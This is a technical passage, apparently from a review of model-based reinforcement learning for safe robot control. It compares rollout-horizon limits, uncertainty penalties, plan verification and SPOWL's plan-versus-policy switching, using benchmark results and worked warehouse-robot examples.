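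$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. The first term exists because the old policy chose the starting states. It shrinks as the rollouts follow the new policy for longer. The second term is the model's error, which grows with every step. Extending a rollout from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the bound only if

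$$\epsilon_{m'}<\gamma^{k}\epsilon_\pi .$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi=0.1$, the best rollout length is 23 steps if $\epsilon_{m'}=0.08$ and six steps if $\epsilon_{m'}=0.095$. Once $\epsilon_{m'}$ reaches 0.1, the best length is zero.

Nobody knows the model's error in the new policy's states before that policy has run. In a more cautious version of the bound, Janner and colleagues replace $\epsilon_{m'}$ with $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$, where $\epsilon_m$ is the error on the old policy's data. This sum is always larger than $\epsilon_\pi$, so under this bound it is best not to use the model at all. They then measured how quickly the error grows as a policy moves away from its training data, and found that it grows more slowly when the model has more data. A well-trained model may therefore meet the condition. But the bound is too loose to set the rollout length, since with 23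 steps and the numbers above it allows a shortfall almost 20 times the largest possible return.

The experiments used tuned rollout lengths, which were one step on some simulated tasks, rose from 1 to 15 during training on Hopper (a one-legged runner), and went up to 25 elsewhere. On Ant, a four-legged runner, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match SAC's performance after 3 million. Keeping the length at one step on Hopper preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained a worse policy than short ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from effectively. Returns in the model also tended to be lower than real returns, the opposite of what model exploitation would produce. These results are averages over five runs, on tasks scored by reward with no separate safety cost.

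Later methods still train on some real data. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, imagined transitions often outnumber real ones by 5 to 20 times once the model is good enough, but the real ones still limit the effect of the model's bias.

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that a policy trained only to maximise reward within the shortest possible rollouts ignores later consequences, because the rollouts contain no information about them. MBPO avoids this by using its critic to estimate the rewards that come after the rollout.

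### Learning where the model is accurate

MBPO uses the same rollout length in every state, although a model may be accurate on open floor and wrong beside a shelf. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) adapts the horizon to each state. Its algorithm, AdaMVE, uses the model to compute better training targets for the critic. A target with horizon $h$ adds up $h$ predicted rewards and uses the critic's estimate for the rest. With $h=0$, the target doesn't use the model.

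Let $W(s,a)$ be the distance between the predicted and actual next state. The error in an $h$-step target is at most a constant times the discounted sum of these one-step errors along the real trajectory. That sum, $E$, satisfies a recursion:

$$E(s,a,h)=W(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[E(s',a',h-1)\big],\qquad E(s,a,0)=0.$$

This has the same form as the critic's update, with model error in place of reward, so a network can learn $E$ from recorded transitions without collecting more experience or running long rollouts.

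Suppose the robot's model makes a one-step error of 1 cm on dry floor and 10 cm on a wet patch, and the robot is two steps from the patch. With $\gamma=0.99$, the learned error is 1 cm for $h=1$ and about 2 cm for $h=2$. For $h=3$ it is $1+0.99\,(1+0.99\cdot10)\approx11.8$ cm, because the third prediction starts on the wet patch. AdaMVE can't set a fixed error limit because the constant in the bound is unknown, so it averages the targets for all horizons with weights proportional to $e^{-E/\tau}$. With $\tau=5$ cm, the three-step target gets less than 4% of the weight.

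The designer also has to decide which next action $a'$ to use in the recursion. The agent's usual action gives the error it can expect, while the action with the largest learned error gives a worst case. The worst case is better suited to an agent whose planner may favor actions the model gets wrong.

Xiao and colleagues tested AdaMVE in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was perfect in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. AdaMVE learned to use a horizon near zero in the fourth room and mastered the task faster than a model-free agent, while an agent with a fixed horizon of five steps diverged. AdaMVE also helped when a point-shaped robot navigated a maze using a model trained in an area without walls.

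AdaMVE brought no improvement while the model was still being trained, because the error estimate couldn't keep up with the changing model. It did better than the alternatives only after the researchers trained the model on the half of each batch with the smallest estimated errors. Training this way is a poor choice for collision avoidance, because contacts are hard to predict and would often fall in the discarded half.

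Another option is to decide during each rollout where to stop. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduces MACURA, a modification of MBPO that ends a rollout where the model's uncertainty becomes too high and trains only on the part before that point. Unlike AdaMVE, MACURA doesn't have to learn a separate error function, but it depends on the uncertainty rising when the model is wrong. In the latent models that Berger and colleagues studied, disagreement stayed low or fell while the error grew, so a cut-off based on disagreement could let a bad rollout continue. Stopping early also leaves the policy with little imagined experience in the least familiar places, which may include the area around a hazard.

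### Penalising uncertainty during training

A penalty lets the agent enter uncertain regions in imagination but makes them less attractive. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced a standard version for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It replaces the predicted reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\lambda u$ is always at least as large as the effect of the model's error on the return, the penalised return in the model is a lower bound on the true return. Raising it then raises a guaranteed minimum. The theorem in *MOPO* says that the learned policy can do about as well as any policy that stays where uncertainty is small.

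The guarantee holds only if $u$ bounds the error. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate that error, because it depends on the unknown true dynamics. The original algorithm uses the largest variance predicted by any network in an ensemble as $u$. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls such estimates heuristics and describes the method as a single iteration of MBPO with penalised rewards. The penalty can also reduce performance. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match an expert even when the dataset contains the expert's behaviour.

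Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, applied the penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot that moves at a commanded speed. Their model runs at 50 steps per second and estimates uncertainty from the variance among five prediction networks that share a common base. They trained policies with several values of $\lambda$ and then tested them outside the model:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Result in the test |
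|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | High imagined reward, but the robot collided with things or could not walk |
| 1.0 | The robot walked, and its real performance matched its progress in training |
| 2.0 or more | The robot stood still or barely moved |

The usable range of weights was narrow. Weights a factor of four apart produced one policy that fell over and another that hardly moved. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weight may need tuning for each task. Tuning it requires tests on the real machine or in a simulator, because the imagined reward looked excellent at low weights.

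They also compared the method with four others in simulation, on a humanoid, a robot arm and ANYmal D, using four kinds of dataset. The penalty mattered most for walking, where unpenalised model-based policies led to falls and collisions. On the arm, these policies were competitive when the data covered the task well.

For the real robot, Li and colleagues recorded about an hour of walking, or 180,000 transitions, and trained a policy without a physics simulator. A video shows that the policy can work on the hardware, but not how often the robot falls. The recorded data came from an expert controller and contained no falls or collisions. They say this made the modelling easier, because the penalty kept the policy within the narrow range of behaviour that the data covered. It also meant the model had no examples of what happens once the robot starts to fall.

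### Penalising an uncertain plan

A planner can subtract the same penalty from a plan's score while the robot is acting. Suppose the warehouse robot compares three ten-step plans: a direct route, a detour and full braking. Reward is metres gained towards the goal, without discounting, and uncertainty is the standard deviation of the ensemble's predicted positions, summed over the steps. The direct route spends four steps on dry floor at 1 cm each and six on a wet patch at 10 cm each, totalling 0.64 m. The detour stays on dry floor, and full braking is the most familiar manoeuvre.

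| Plan | First action | Predicted progress | Total uncertainty | Score, $\lambda=0$ | Score, $\lambda=1$ | Score, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the wet patch | Straight ahead | 2.0 m | 0.64 m | **2.0** | 1.36 | −4.4 |
| Dry detour | Steer left | 1.7 m | 0.10 m | 1.7 | **1.60** | 0.7 |
| Stop | Brake | 1.0 m | 0.02 m | 1.0 | 0.98 | **0.8** |

Without the penalty, the robot drives straight ahead. It steers left once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.3/0.54, or about 0.56. At $\lambda=10$ it stops, even though the detour is safe. The large weights caused the same excessive caution in ANYmal D.

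If all the networks omit a box on the dry detour, the penalty steers the robot towards the box. In Wang's task, a disagreement penalty was the planner's only guard against obstacles, and it did not reduce collisions. A penalty on reward also allows a plan to offset its uncertainty by making more progress. If the route across the patch gained 3 m, the planner would choose it again at $\lambda=1$. To prevent this, the designer can add the uncertainty to the predicted safety cost and reject any plan whose total exceeds the limit, however much progress the model predicts.

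### Executing only part of a plan

Some controllers execute several actions from one plan before they plan again. The more actions they execute, the more they depend on the plan's later predictions. *Acting upon Imagination* (Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica, 2021) proposes four tests for whether to continue with a plan. The tests use recent prediction errors, the model's confidence in an action compared with its execution, or changes in the projected states or rewards. They reduced computation by 20% to 80%, depending on the environment, while the reward remained acceptable.

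These tests save computing time compared with replanning after every action. But a controller that already replans that often would rely more on the model if it continued an old plan, because it would be acting on predictions it could have replaced. The warehouse robot replans every 0.1 s, so the tests would save it computing time without making it safer. Partial execution reduces reliance on the model only for a machine that would otherwise carry out a long plan without checking it.

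Large models often plan many actions at once because planning is slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Imagination*, study a model that predicts up to 64 robot actions together with the camera images that should result. A small second network, the verifier, compares the latest real image with the predicted ones. It also receives the remaining actions and the task instruction, and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is below 0.5, the robot discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one. A check takes 0.015 s, compared with 1.9 s for a rival method that reruns the full model.

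The researchers trained the verifier on successful and failed runs, and on good plans they corrupted, for example by swapping actions or reversing the gripper. They tested it on 50 simulated tasks with randomised scenes and on six tasks with a real two-armed robot.

| Method | Simulated success | Real success | Real time per task | Real planning calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always execute 16 actions | 83.8% | 65.8% | 84 s | 25.4 |
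| Always execute 64 actions | 87.4% | 61.7% | 39 s | 6.4 |
| Verifier decides | 88.2% | 75.0% | 41 s | 6.6 |

In simulation, the verifier's advantage over always executing 64 actions is small. With 100 runs per task, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five, based on an unpaired test. The real-robot result is stronger. Success rates on individual tasks are all multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 trials per task. If that was the number of trials, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 75.0% and 61.7% about one time in 40.

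Comparing images alone worked less well. A rule that replanned when the latent representations of the predicted and real images differed too much reached 85.4% in simulation. Many visible differences are harmless, but a small shift in an object's position can make the next grasp fail. But removing the predicted images from the verifier's inputs did reduce success on the five hardest tasks, from 76.4% to 71.6%.

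The verifier is too unreliable to serve as a collision alarm. Its AUC for identifying failed runs was 0.786. Matched runs that executed the plan without a verifier failed 31.6% of the time when the verifier's output was to continue, and 77.8% of the time when it was to replan. Replanning is also a limited response to an alarm, because the new plan comes from the same model. It corrects a plan that has gone out of date, for instance because an object slipped, but if the model is wrong about friction, the new plan contains the same error.

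### Giving distant predictions less weight

A planner can also keep a long horizon and give the later predictions less influence on the score. Du, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ELVIS*, do this with several critics. At each predicted state, the planner takes the mean $\mu$ of their estimates and mixes it with the rest of the rollout:

$$G_t=\hat r_t+\gamma\,\mu_{t+1}+\gamma\lambda_t\,(G_{t+1}-\mu_{t+1}).$$

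Here $\lambda_t$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the penalty weight above. When it is 0, the score uses the critics in place of everything after the next state, and when it is 1, the score continues along the rollout. If $\lambda_t$ is 0.9 at every step, a reward ten steps ahead keeps 35% of its usual weight, compared with 0.1% if $\lambda_t$ is 0.5.

ELVIS lowers $\lambda_t$ when $\mu+\beta\sigma$ is high, where $\mu$ is the estimated value, $\sigma$ is the critics' disagreement and $\beta$ is a constant. A high estimated value therefore shortens the effective look-ahead even if the critics agree. Du and colleagues designed the rule to help exploration, since an agent that has found a promising state has less need to look further ahead. The rule could be harmful for collision avoidance, because if the critics overrate a state just before a shelf, the planner gives less weight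 to the steps in which the model correctly predicts the impact. A safety-oriented version could use disagreement alone to lower $\lambda_t$ and add a penalty where the critics disagree.

ELVIS ranked first or second against DreamerV3 and the planner TD-MPC2 on each of 14 simulated tasks with camera images. Planning 15 steps ahead worked much better than planning five, but performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the uncertainty-based weighting. These results suggest that a planner can benefit from distant predictions if it gives less weight to the uncertain ones.

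A real robot had to spray sand evenly over a surface while dust obscured the camera. Over five trials per method, surface roughness was 2.2 mm with ELVIS, 9.3 mm with DreamerV3 and 16.3 mm with TD-MPC2. These differences can't be attributed to the weighting alone, because TD-MPC2 lacks ELVIS's memory of past observations and DreamerV3 does not plan while acting.

### What a shorter horizon costs

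A shorter horizon limits compounding error, but the planner then depends on the critic to account for hazards beyond it. SPOWL, for example, plans only three steps ahead and relies on its cost critic for almost everything after that. Discounting does little to reduce the effect of the critic's errors. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error keeps 97% of its full size after three steps and 90% after eleven.

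The robot can avoid this dependence for stationary obstacles by slowing down until it can stop within the new horizon. It needs one step for the current action and $v/2$ seconds to brake, so with $H$ steps of 0.1 s the speed limit is

$$v\le0.2\,(H-1)\ \text{m/s}.$$

That gives a speed limit of 2 m/s for a horizon of eleven steps, 1 m/s for six and 0.4 m/s for three. The controller should therefore lower the speed limit whenever it shortens the horizon. At full braking, the robot takes 0.75 m to slow from 2 to 1 m/s and another 0.25 m to stop, the same 1 m it needs to stop directly from 2 m/s. Slowing first therefore adds no stopping distance, provided the robot starts braking at once.

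Shortening the planning horizon is enough when the model's one-step error is still normal, only its later predictions are inaccurate, and the robot can stop within the shorter horizon. The controller can check the first two conditions by comparing the model's error one step ahead with its error eight or ten steps ahead.

A wet floor fails this test. Suppose it halves the braking rate to 1 m/s², while the model still assumes 2 m/s². After three steps of braking from full speed, the predicted position is wrong by only 4.5 cm, so a short plan looks accurate, but the robot needs 2 m to stop instead of 1 m. The model is already wrong at the first step, when the speed is 1.9 m/s instead of the predicted 1.8 m/s, and a critic trained on dry floor has learned the wrong stopping distance too. Shortening the plan would hide the problem. Another controller has to take over while at least 2 m of clear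 floor remain.

The same applies when the latent state omits an obstacle that another sensor detects, because a plan of any length from that state won't account for the obstacle. It also applies when the robot can't slow down in time to meet the speed limit for the shorter horizon.

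## Switching by comparing the plan with the policy

When the model is wrong from the first step, the controller needs an action that doesn't come from the plan. It can switch to a learned policy after an alarm, or it can compare the plan with the policy at every step, as Latyshev and colleagues' SPOWL controller does. SPOWL computes a planned action and the policy's action, estimates the long-run reward and safety cost of each, and executes the planned one only if its estimates are at least as good on both. How well this protects against a wrong model depends on where the estimates come from.

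### The parts of SPOWL

SPOWL extends TD-MPC2, a controller that plans three steps ahead with MPPI, using a latent model, reward critics and a policy. SPOWL adds a safety cost to each of these parts.

The encoder turns lidar readings and the robot's own measurements into a latent state $z_t$. From this state and an action, separate networks predict the next latent state, the reward and the safety cost. No network reconstructs the observation, so the latent state only needs to retain what helps predict rewards, costs and later latent states. When Latyshev and colleagues added a reconstruction network, return fell and safety didn't improve. But in *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) found that a controller working mainly from camera images depended strongly on the reconstruction loss to reduce cost. A designer should therefore test whether reconstruction helps with the machine's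 own sensors.

Five reward critics and five cost critics estimate what happens after the plan ends. For a recorded transition with safety cost $c_t$, the training target for the cost critics is

$$Q^c_t=c_t+\gamma_c\,\bar Q^c\big(\hat z_{t+1},\pi(\hat z_{t+1})\big),$$

where $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted next latent state and $\bar Q^c$ is a slowly updated copy of the critics. The recorded cost is real, but the rest of the target depends on the model's prediction and the policy's next action. The critics therefore estimate the cost of following the policy, even when the planner chose the recorded action.

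The policy learns to choose actions that the reward critics rate highly, with a bonus for randomness that encourages exploration. A penalty applies when the predicted long-run cost exceeds 0.1. If $\Delta$ is the average excess over a batch of states, the penalty is

$$\lambda\Delta+\tfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2,$$

and $\lambda$ then changes to $\lambda+\mu\Delta$, but never falls below zero. Suppose the average predicted cost is 0.3, so $\Delta=0.2$, with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\mu=1$. The penalty is 0.12 and $\lambda$ rises to 0.7, so the same excess costs more in the next update. This method, called an augmented Lagrangian, limits an average over states. Low predicted costs on open floor can offset high ones beside a shelf.

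### Thresholds from the policy's own rollouts

SPOWL's planner compares candidate plans with the policy instead of using a fixed cost limit. It rolls the policy out several times in the world model and averages the predicted returns and costs. A candidate passes if its predicted return is at least the average return and its predicted cost is no higher than the average cost.

Suppose the warehouse robot is approaching a gap between two shelves. Three policy rollouts and three sampled plans have these predicted values:

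| Candidate | Predicted return | Predicted cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rollout 1 | 5.4 | 0.02 | Return too low |
| Policy rollout 2 | 5.8 | 0.05 | Cost too high |
| Policy rollout 3 | 6.2 | 0.05 | Cost too high |
| Slow slightly and keep to the middle | 6.4 | 0.03 | Passes |
| Keep full speed | 7.1 | 0.09 | Cost too high |
| Brake to a stop | 5.2 | 0.01 | Return too low |

The thresholds are a return of 5.8 and a cost of 0.04, so only one plan passes. The planner rejects braking, the safest option, because it earns less than the policy's average return. SPOWL therefore can't choose a plan that gives up reward for safety unless the policy already behaves that way.

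If several candidates pass, the planner keeps those with the highest returns and samples the next round around them. If none pass, it uses the policy's rollouts instead. In the example, no candidate would pass without the plan through the middle, since each policy rollout misses one of the two averages. If no candidate passes in the last round, the action the planner returns comes from a policy rollout.

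SafeDreamer, by Huang and colleagues, responds differently when too few candidate plans meet its fixed cost limit. Its planner ranks all the candidates by predicted cost and ignores reward until enough safe ones appear. In the example, it would then prefer braking. This is the more cautious response as long as the predicted costs are right.

Latyshev and colleagues chose moving thresholds after trying fixed limits from 1 to 25 on the predicted long-run cost. With low limits, the agent hardly learned, because its early policy was unsafe and almost every plan had a high predicted cost. With higher limits, violations rose steeply. When they counted only the cost predicted within the three planned steps, the agent detected some violations too late. A threshold based on the policy starts high and falls as the policy becomes safer. This lets the agent explore but also allows dangerous plans early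 in training, since a plan with a predicted cost of 0.39 passes if the policy's average predicted cost is 0.4.

### The final comparison

Once the planner has settled on an action $a_{\text{plan}}$, SPOWL compares it with the policy's action. It executes the planned action only if

$$\hat Q(z_t,a_{\text{plan}})\ge\hat Q(z_t,\pi(z_t))\quad\text{and}\quad \hat Q^c(z_t,a_{\text{plan}})\le\hat Q^c(z_t,\pi(z_t)),$$

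where $\hat Q$ and $\hat Q^c$ are the averages of the reward critics and the cost critics. Otherwise it executes the policy's action. The comparison covers only the first action of the plan and assumes that the policy takes over afterwards.

With exact critics, if the executed action followed by the policy never has a higher expected cost than the policy alone, then applying the rule at every step doesn't raise the expected cost either. By the same reasoning, the expected return doesn't fall. Both guarantees follow from the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning.

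The guarantee is sensitive to critic error. Suppose the reward critics estimate a value of 6.2 for the planned action and 5.8 for the policy's action. The planned action has the higher estimate, so the choice depends on the cost comparison. The table shows how an error of 0.01 changes the choice.

| Case | Planned action: true cost | Planned action: estimate | Policy's action: true cost | Policy's action: estimate | Executed |
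|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact critics, plan is safer | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.040 | Plan |
| Exact critics, plan is riskier | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.040 | Policy |
| Plan's cost underestimated | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.040 | Plan |
| Policy's cost overestimated | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.050 | Plan |
| Plan's cost overestimated | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.040 | Policy |

In the third and fourth cases, the robot takes the riskier action. In the fourth, overestimating the policy's cost makes the controller less careful, because that estimate is the limit for the plan. This case is easy to overlook because overestimating a cost normally makes a controller more careful. An equal error in both estimates does not affect the choice.

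A half-point increase in collision risk per decision can accumulate quickly because the robot makes ten decisions a second. If every cost estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, each decision can raise the expected cost by as much as $2\delta$, and the total increase is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma_c)$. With $\delta=0.005$ and $\gamma_c=0.99$, that bound is 1. This is uninformative because a collision costs 1 and ends the run, so the increase could never exceed 1 anyway.

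### Results on Safety Gymnasium

Latyshev and colleagues tested SPOWL on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with a separate safety cost. Point and Car are simple moving robots, while Doggo and Ant have legs. In the Goal tasks, the robot must reach target positions, and PointGoal2 has more obstacles than PointGoal1. In the other two tasks, the robot pushes an object or presses buttons among moving obstacles. The table gives the average return and total safety cost per episode after 5 million training steps.

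| Task | SPOWL: return | SPOWL: cost | TD-MPC2: return | TD-MPC2: cost | SafeDreamer: return | SafeDreamer: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 27.4 | 179.0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 20.8 | 34.2 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 33.4 | 103.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.2 | 6.6 | 0 |
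| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 27.9 | 72.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 61.0 | 70.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

TD-MPC2 ignores the safety cost, so its return indicates what an agent can earn when safety is not a constraint. On PointGoal1, SPOWL earned 98% of that return with 97% less safety cost. Safety reduced return more on harder tasks, and SPOWL earned only half of TD-MPC2's return on PointGoal2 and 30% on PointButton1.

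SafeDreamer had a lower cost than SPOWL on five of the seven tasks. On PointGoal2 its cost was zero, but its return was less than 40% of SPOWL's. Which method is better on that task depends on the application. If a single violation is unacceptable, SPOWL's average cost of 4.8 per episode rules it out, whatever its return. SafeDreamer's zero costs on DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1 are weaker evidence of safety, because its return on those tasks was almost zero. Huang and colleagues point out that episodes start in a safe place, so a robot can avoid all cost by standing still.

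The comparison may also understate what SafeDreamer can do. Huang and colleagues tested it mostly with camera images and trained it for 2 million steps. They report nearly zero cost, with returns on PointGoal1 and PointPush1 that matched those of DreamerV3, which doesn't account for safety. Latyshev and colleagues gave every algorithm lidar and body measurements instead of images, and SafeDreamer's cost on PointGoal1 then varied widely, at 10.3 ± 9.5. On AntGoal1, it couldn't start collecting data because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps and the task can end sooner, so its score there reflects this incompatibility more than its planning.

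SPOWL's final costs also exclude violations during training. On PointGoal1, its cost averaged 0.0133 per step over all of training, compared with 0.0515 for TD-MPC2. Over 5 million steps, the total is about 66,500 for SPOWL and 257,500 for TD-MPC2. Episodes appear to last about 1,000 steps, judging from TD-MPC2's figures, so SPOWL's final cost was about 0.0015 per step, roughly a ninth of its training average. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations can occur early in training, before the policy is safe.

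### Planning alone and the policy alone

Latyshev and colleagues also ran SPOWL with only planned actions and with only the policy's actions. Neither version was better on every task. On PointGoal1, where the dynamics are simple, planning did well on return but was slower to reduce cost, because the data contained few unsafe transitions. On PointPush1, planning helped the robot avoid leaving the object where it would cause trouble later. On DoggoGoal1, the policy improved much faster, and planning caught up only near the end of training. Planning had the lower cost early on, mainly because the robot couldn't yet control its legs well enough to move around.

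Switching did better overall than either version, with the clearest gain on PointPush1. Huang and colleagues' SafeDreamer results also suggest that planning and policies have different strengths. A version that planned while acting earned more reward on PointButton1, where obstacles move, but a version that used only a trained policy earned more on PointPush1 because it learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push quickly. The planning versions had trouble finding this manoeuvre with short plans and limited samples.

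Over 60% of SPOWL's executed actions came from the planner, which Latyshev and colleagues take as a sign that the plans are generally reliable. This is more often than chance would explain, since the planned action would win about a quarter of the time if the two actions were equally good and independent random errors decided both comparisons. But the planner searches for actions that the same critics score highly, so its actions can be expected to win often even when those scores are wrong. The 60% may also include actions that the planner copied from the policy's rollouts because no other candidate passed.

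### Model error in the policy and in the rule

Latyshev and colleagues' claim that model uncertainty doesn't affect the policy holds only while the policy acts. Model errors can affect the policy during training, because it shares the planner's encoder and trains on predicted latent states. They can also affect it through the critics, because the critics' targets use predicted latent states and the policy is trained to choose actions the critics score highly. The final comparison between the planner's action and the policy's action needs no rollout, but it uses the same critics to score both.

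SPOWL limits the model's influence on the policy by starting its short training rollouts from recorded states and using recorded rewards and costs. If the model is accurate over a few steps, its errors may affect this policy much less than they would affect one trained on long imagined rollouts.

A larger gap in the rule is that none of its inputs measures whether past predictions came true. It always makes the same choice given the same latent state and pair of actions. The wet floor doubles the robot's stopping distance to 2 m, so neither action can prevent a collision at 1.5 m from a shelf, but critics trained on dry floor might still give both a cost of 0.01. A one-step residual would reveal the weaker braking, but SPOWL doesn't use one.

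The rule also sets no absolute limit on estimated cost. If the estimated costs are 0.60 for the plan and 0.70 for the policy, it executes the plan, provided the plan's estimated reward is high enough. An emergency stop is available only if the planner or the policy proposes it. Rules that switch at a fixed threshold can address this.

Comparing values has one advantage over monitoring model error, because a plan can be bad even if the model is good. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which only one of ten actions is right at each step and any mistake rules out reward. With a perfect model, a search through 1,000 random sequences finds a correct three-step plan 63% of the time. For ten steps, the probability is one in ten million. Monitoring model error would not detect such a failed search, but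 a good critic would rate the policy's correct action higher.

The researchers also found a practical case when they added TD-MPC2's planning procedure to MR.Q, an agent that normally acts with its policy alone. The two agents' models were about equally accurate on simulated control tasks, but planning improved TD-MPC2 and made MR.Q worse. The researchers attribute the difference to the critics, which overestimated values once the planner collected the data.

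### Critics trained on the planner's data

In TD-MPC2, the planner chooses the actions in the training data, but the critics learn to estimate the policy's return. Their targets use an estimated value for the policy's action in the next state. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors (2025)* explains that the agent may have little experience with that action, so this estimate is often wrong. The error then carries over into later targets and the scores of new plans.

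*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show why more experience may not correct the critic's error. An agent can reach two end states, and the critic overrates the worse one. When the agent starts on the left, looking one step ahead is enough to find the better state, so it never visits the worse one and the error remains. When it later starts on the right, the error leads it to the worse state. An agent that followed the critic without looking ahead would have visited the overrated state earlier and corrected its value.

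To measure the effect in TD-MPC2, they compared the critics' estimates with the policy's average return over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15% too high for a one-legged robot that has to stand and 231% too high for a trotting dog. For a humanoid with hands, they were 746% too high on one task and 2,159% on a running task. The largest percentages are partly due to the policy's low returns, since even a moderate overestimate is a large percentage of a small return. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, report that TD-MPC2's policy earned a return of only 8 on the humanoid running task, compared with 136 for the planner.

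Lin and colleagues also bound how much the gap between planner and policy can grow from one round of training to the next. With a three-step plan and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is about 66 times the previous gap, plus terms for other errors. They call the bound loose, and it shows only that the gap could grow. The measured overestimates are much better evidence that the gap matters.

Spieler and Behnke repeated the measurement on a running dog and found a smaller error, which changed from overestimation early in training to underestimation at the end. A designer therefore can't correct the critics by subtracting a fixed amount. Critics were more accurate when trained on data the planner collected. Those trained without the planner's data gave nearly the same value to every episode of a much better policy, presumably because they had never seen good actions.

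When a controller can fall back on its policy, the performance gap between the full controller and the policy alone matters as much as the critic error. Spieler and Behnke compared the two for TD-MPC2 and BMPC on eight tasks from each of three benchmarks, using three training runs and ten test episodes per run. BMPC trains its policy to imitate the planner.

| Benchmark | TD-MPC2, planning | TD-MPC2, policy alone | BMPC, planning | BMPC, policy alone |
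|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control, mean return | 657 | 367 | 711 | 706 |
| HumanoidBench, mean return | 761 | 224 | 769 | 428 |
| Meta-World, success rate | 67% | 38% | 58% | 83% |

TD-MPC2's policy would be a poor fallback on many of these tasks, because it is trained to guide the planner's search rather than to act alone. BMPC's policy was nearly as good as its planner on the first benchmark and better on the third. None of these tasks has a safety cost, so the figures don't show which controller would avoid more collisions.

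SPOWL has the same basic mismatch, since its critics also evaluate the policy while the planner supplies most of the data. The problem is probably milder than in TD-MPC2, because the policy supplies up to 40% of the actions. Latyshev and colleagues don't compare the critics' estimates with the actual long-run costs, so the size of the error is unknown. The error is likely to be in the dangerous direction, because both the policy and the planner look for actions with a low estimated cost, which favours actions whose cost the critics underestimate.

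### Making the comparison more reliable

One remedy is to keep the policy close to the actions in the data. Lin and colleagues add a term to the policy's training objective that favours actions the planner is likely to have chosen. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It brought the critics' estimates closer to the true returns and more than doubled the average return on 14 humanoid tasks. Training the policy purely by imitation worked almost as well on two test tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding unfamiliar actions. However, a policy that copies the planner is also likely to copy its mistakes, which is a drawback in a fallback.

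The recorded actions also go out of date as the planner improves. BMPC replans from old states to get fresh examples, but *EfficientTDMPC (2026)* warns that the model may have no training data for the new actions. It therefore adds an uncertainty penalty when it replans, so that the policy learns recent actions the model can predict well. *Beyond Policy Alignment (2026)* also changes the critics' targets. It uses the rewards the planner obtained until the recorded sequence ends, and the learned model after that. Applying this to safety costs would replace some predicted costs with measured ones.

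Chang and colleagues instead take the lowest estimate from several reward critics, which counteracts optimism about unfamiliar actions. On more than 50 tasks, their agent did better than leading agents with and without planning. For safety cost, the pessimistic choice is the highest estimate. But when Latyshev and colleagues used the highest estimate in the cost critics' targets, the critics overestimated cost and the solutions got worse. The lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, so they used the average.

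A designer can leave the training targets unchanged and apply pessimism only in the final comparison. Suppose five cost critics rate the planned action at 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.065, and the policy's action averages 0.04. The plan is accepted if it is judged by its average, 0.035, but rejected if it is judged by its highest estimate. Spieler and Behnke provide some support for using the critics' spread this way. For BMPC on the running dog, the rank correlation between the critics' disagreement and the size of their error was 0.68, both with the planner and with the policy alone. However, these were reward critics on a single task, and disagreement can't reveal an error that all the critics share.

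Using the same spread as a penalty inside the planner worked less well, reducing TD-MPC2's average score on all three benchmarks. On HumanoidBench, the mean fell from 761 to 166. Nearly all of that drop came from one reaching task, where the return fell from 5,037 to 399. Across the other seven tasks, the mean fell by about 12%. The penalty multiplies the critics' spread by their average estimate, which may explain why it reduced returns most on the task where they were highest.

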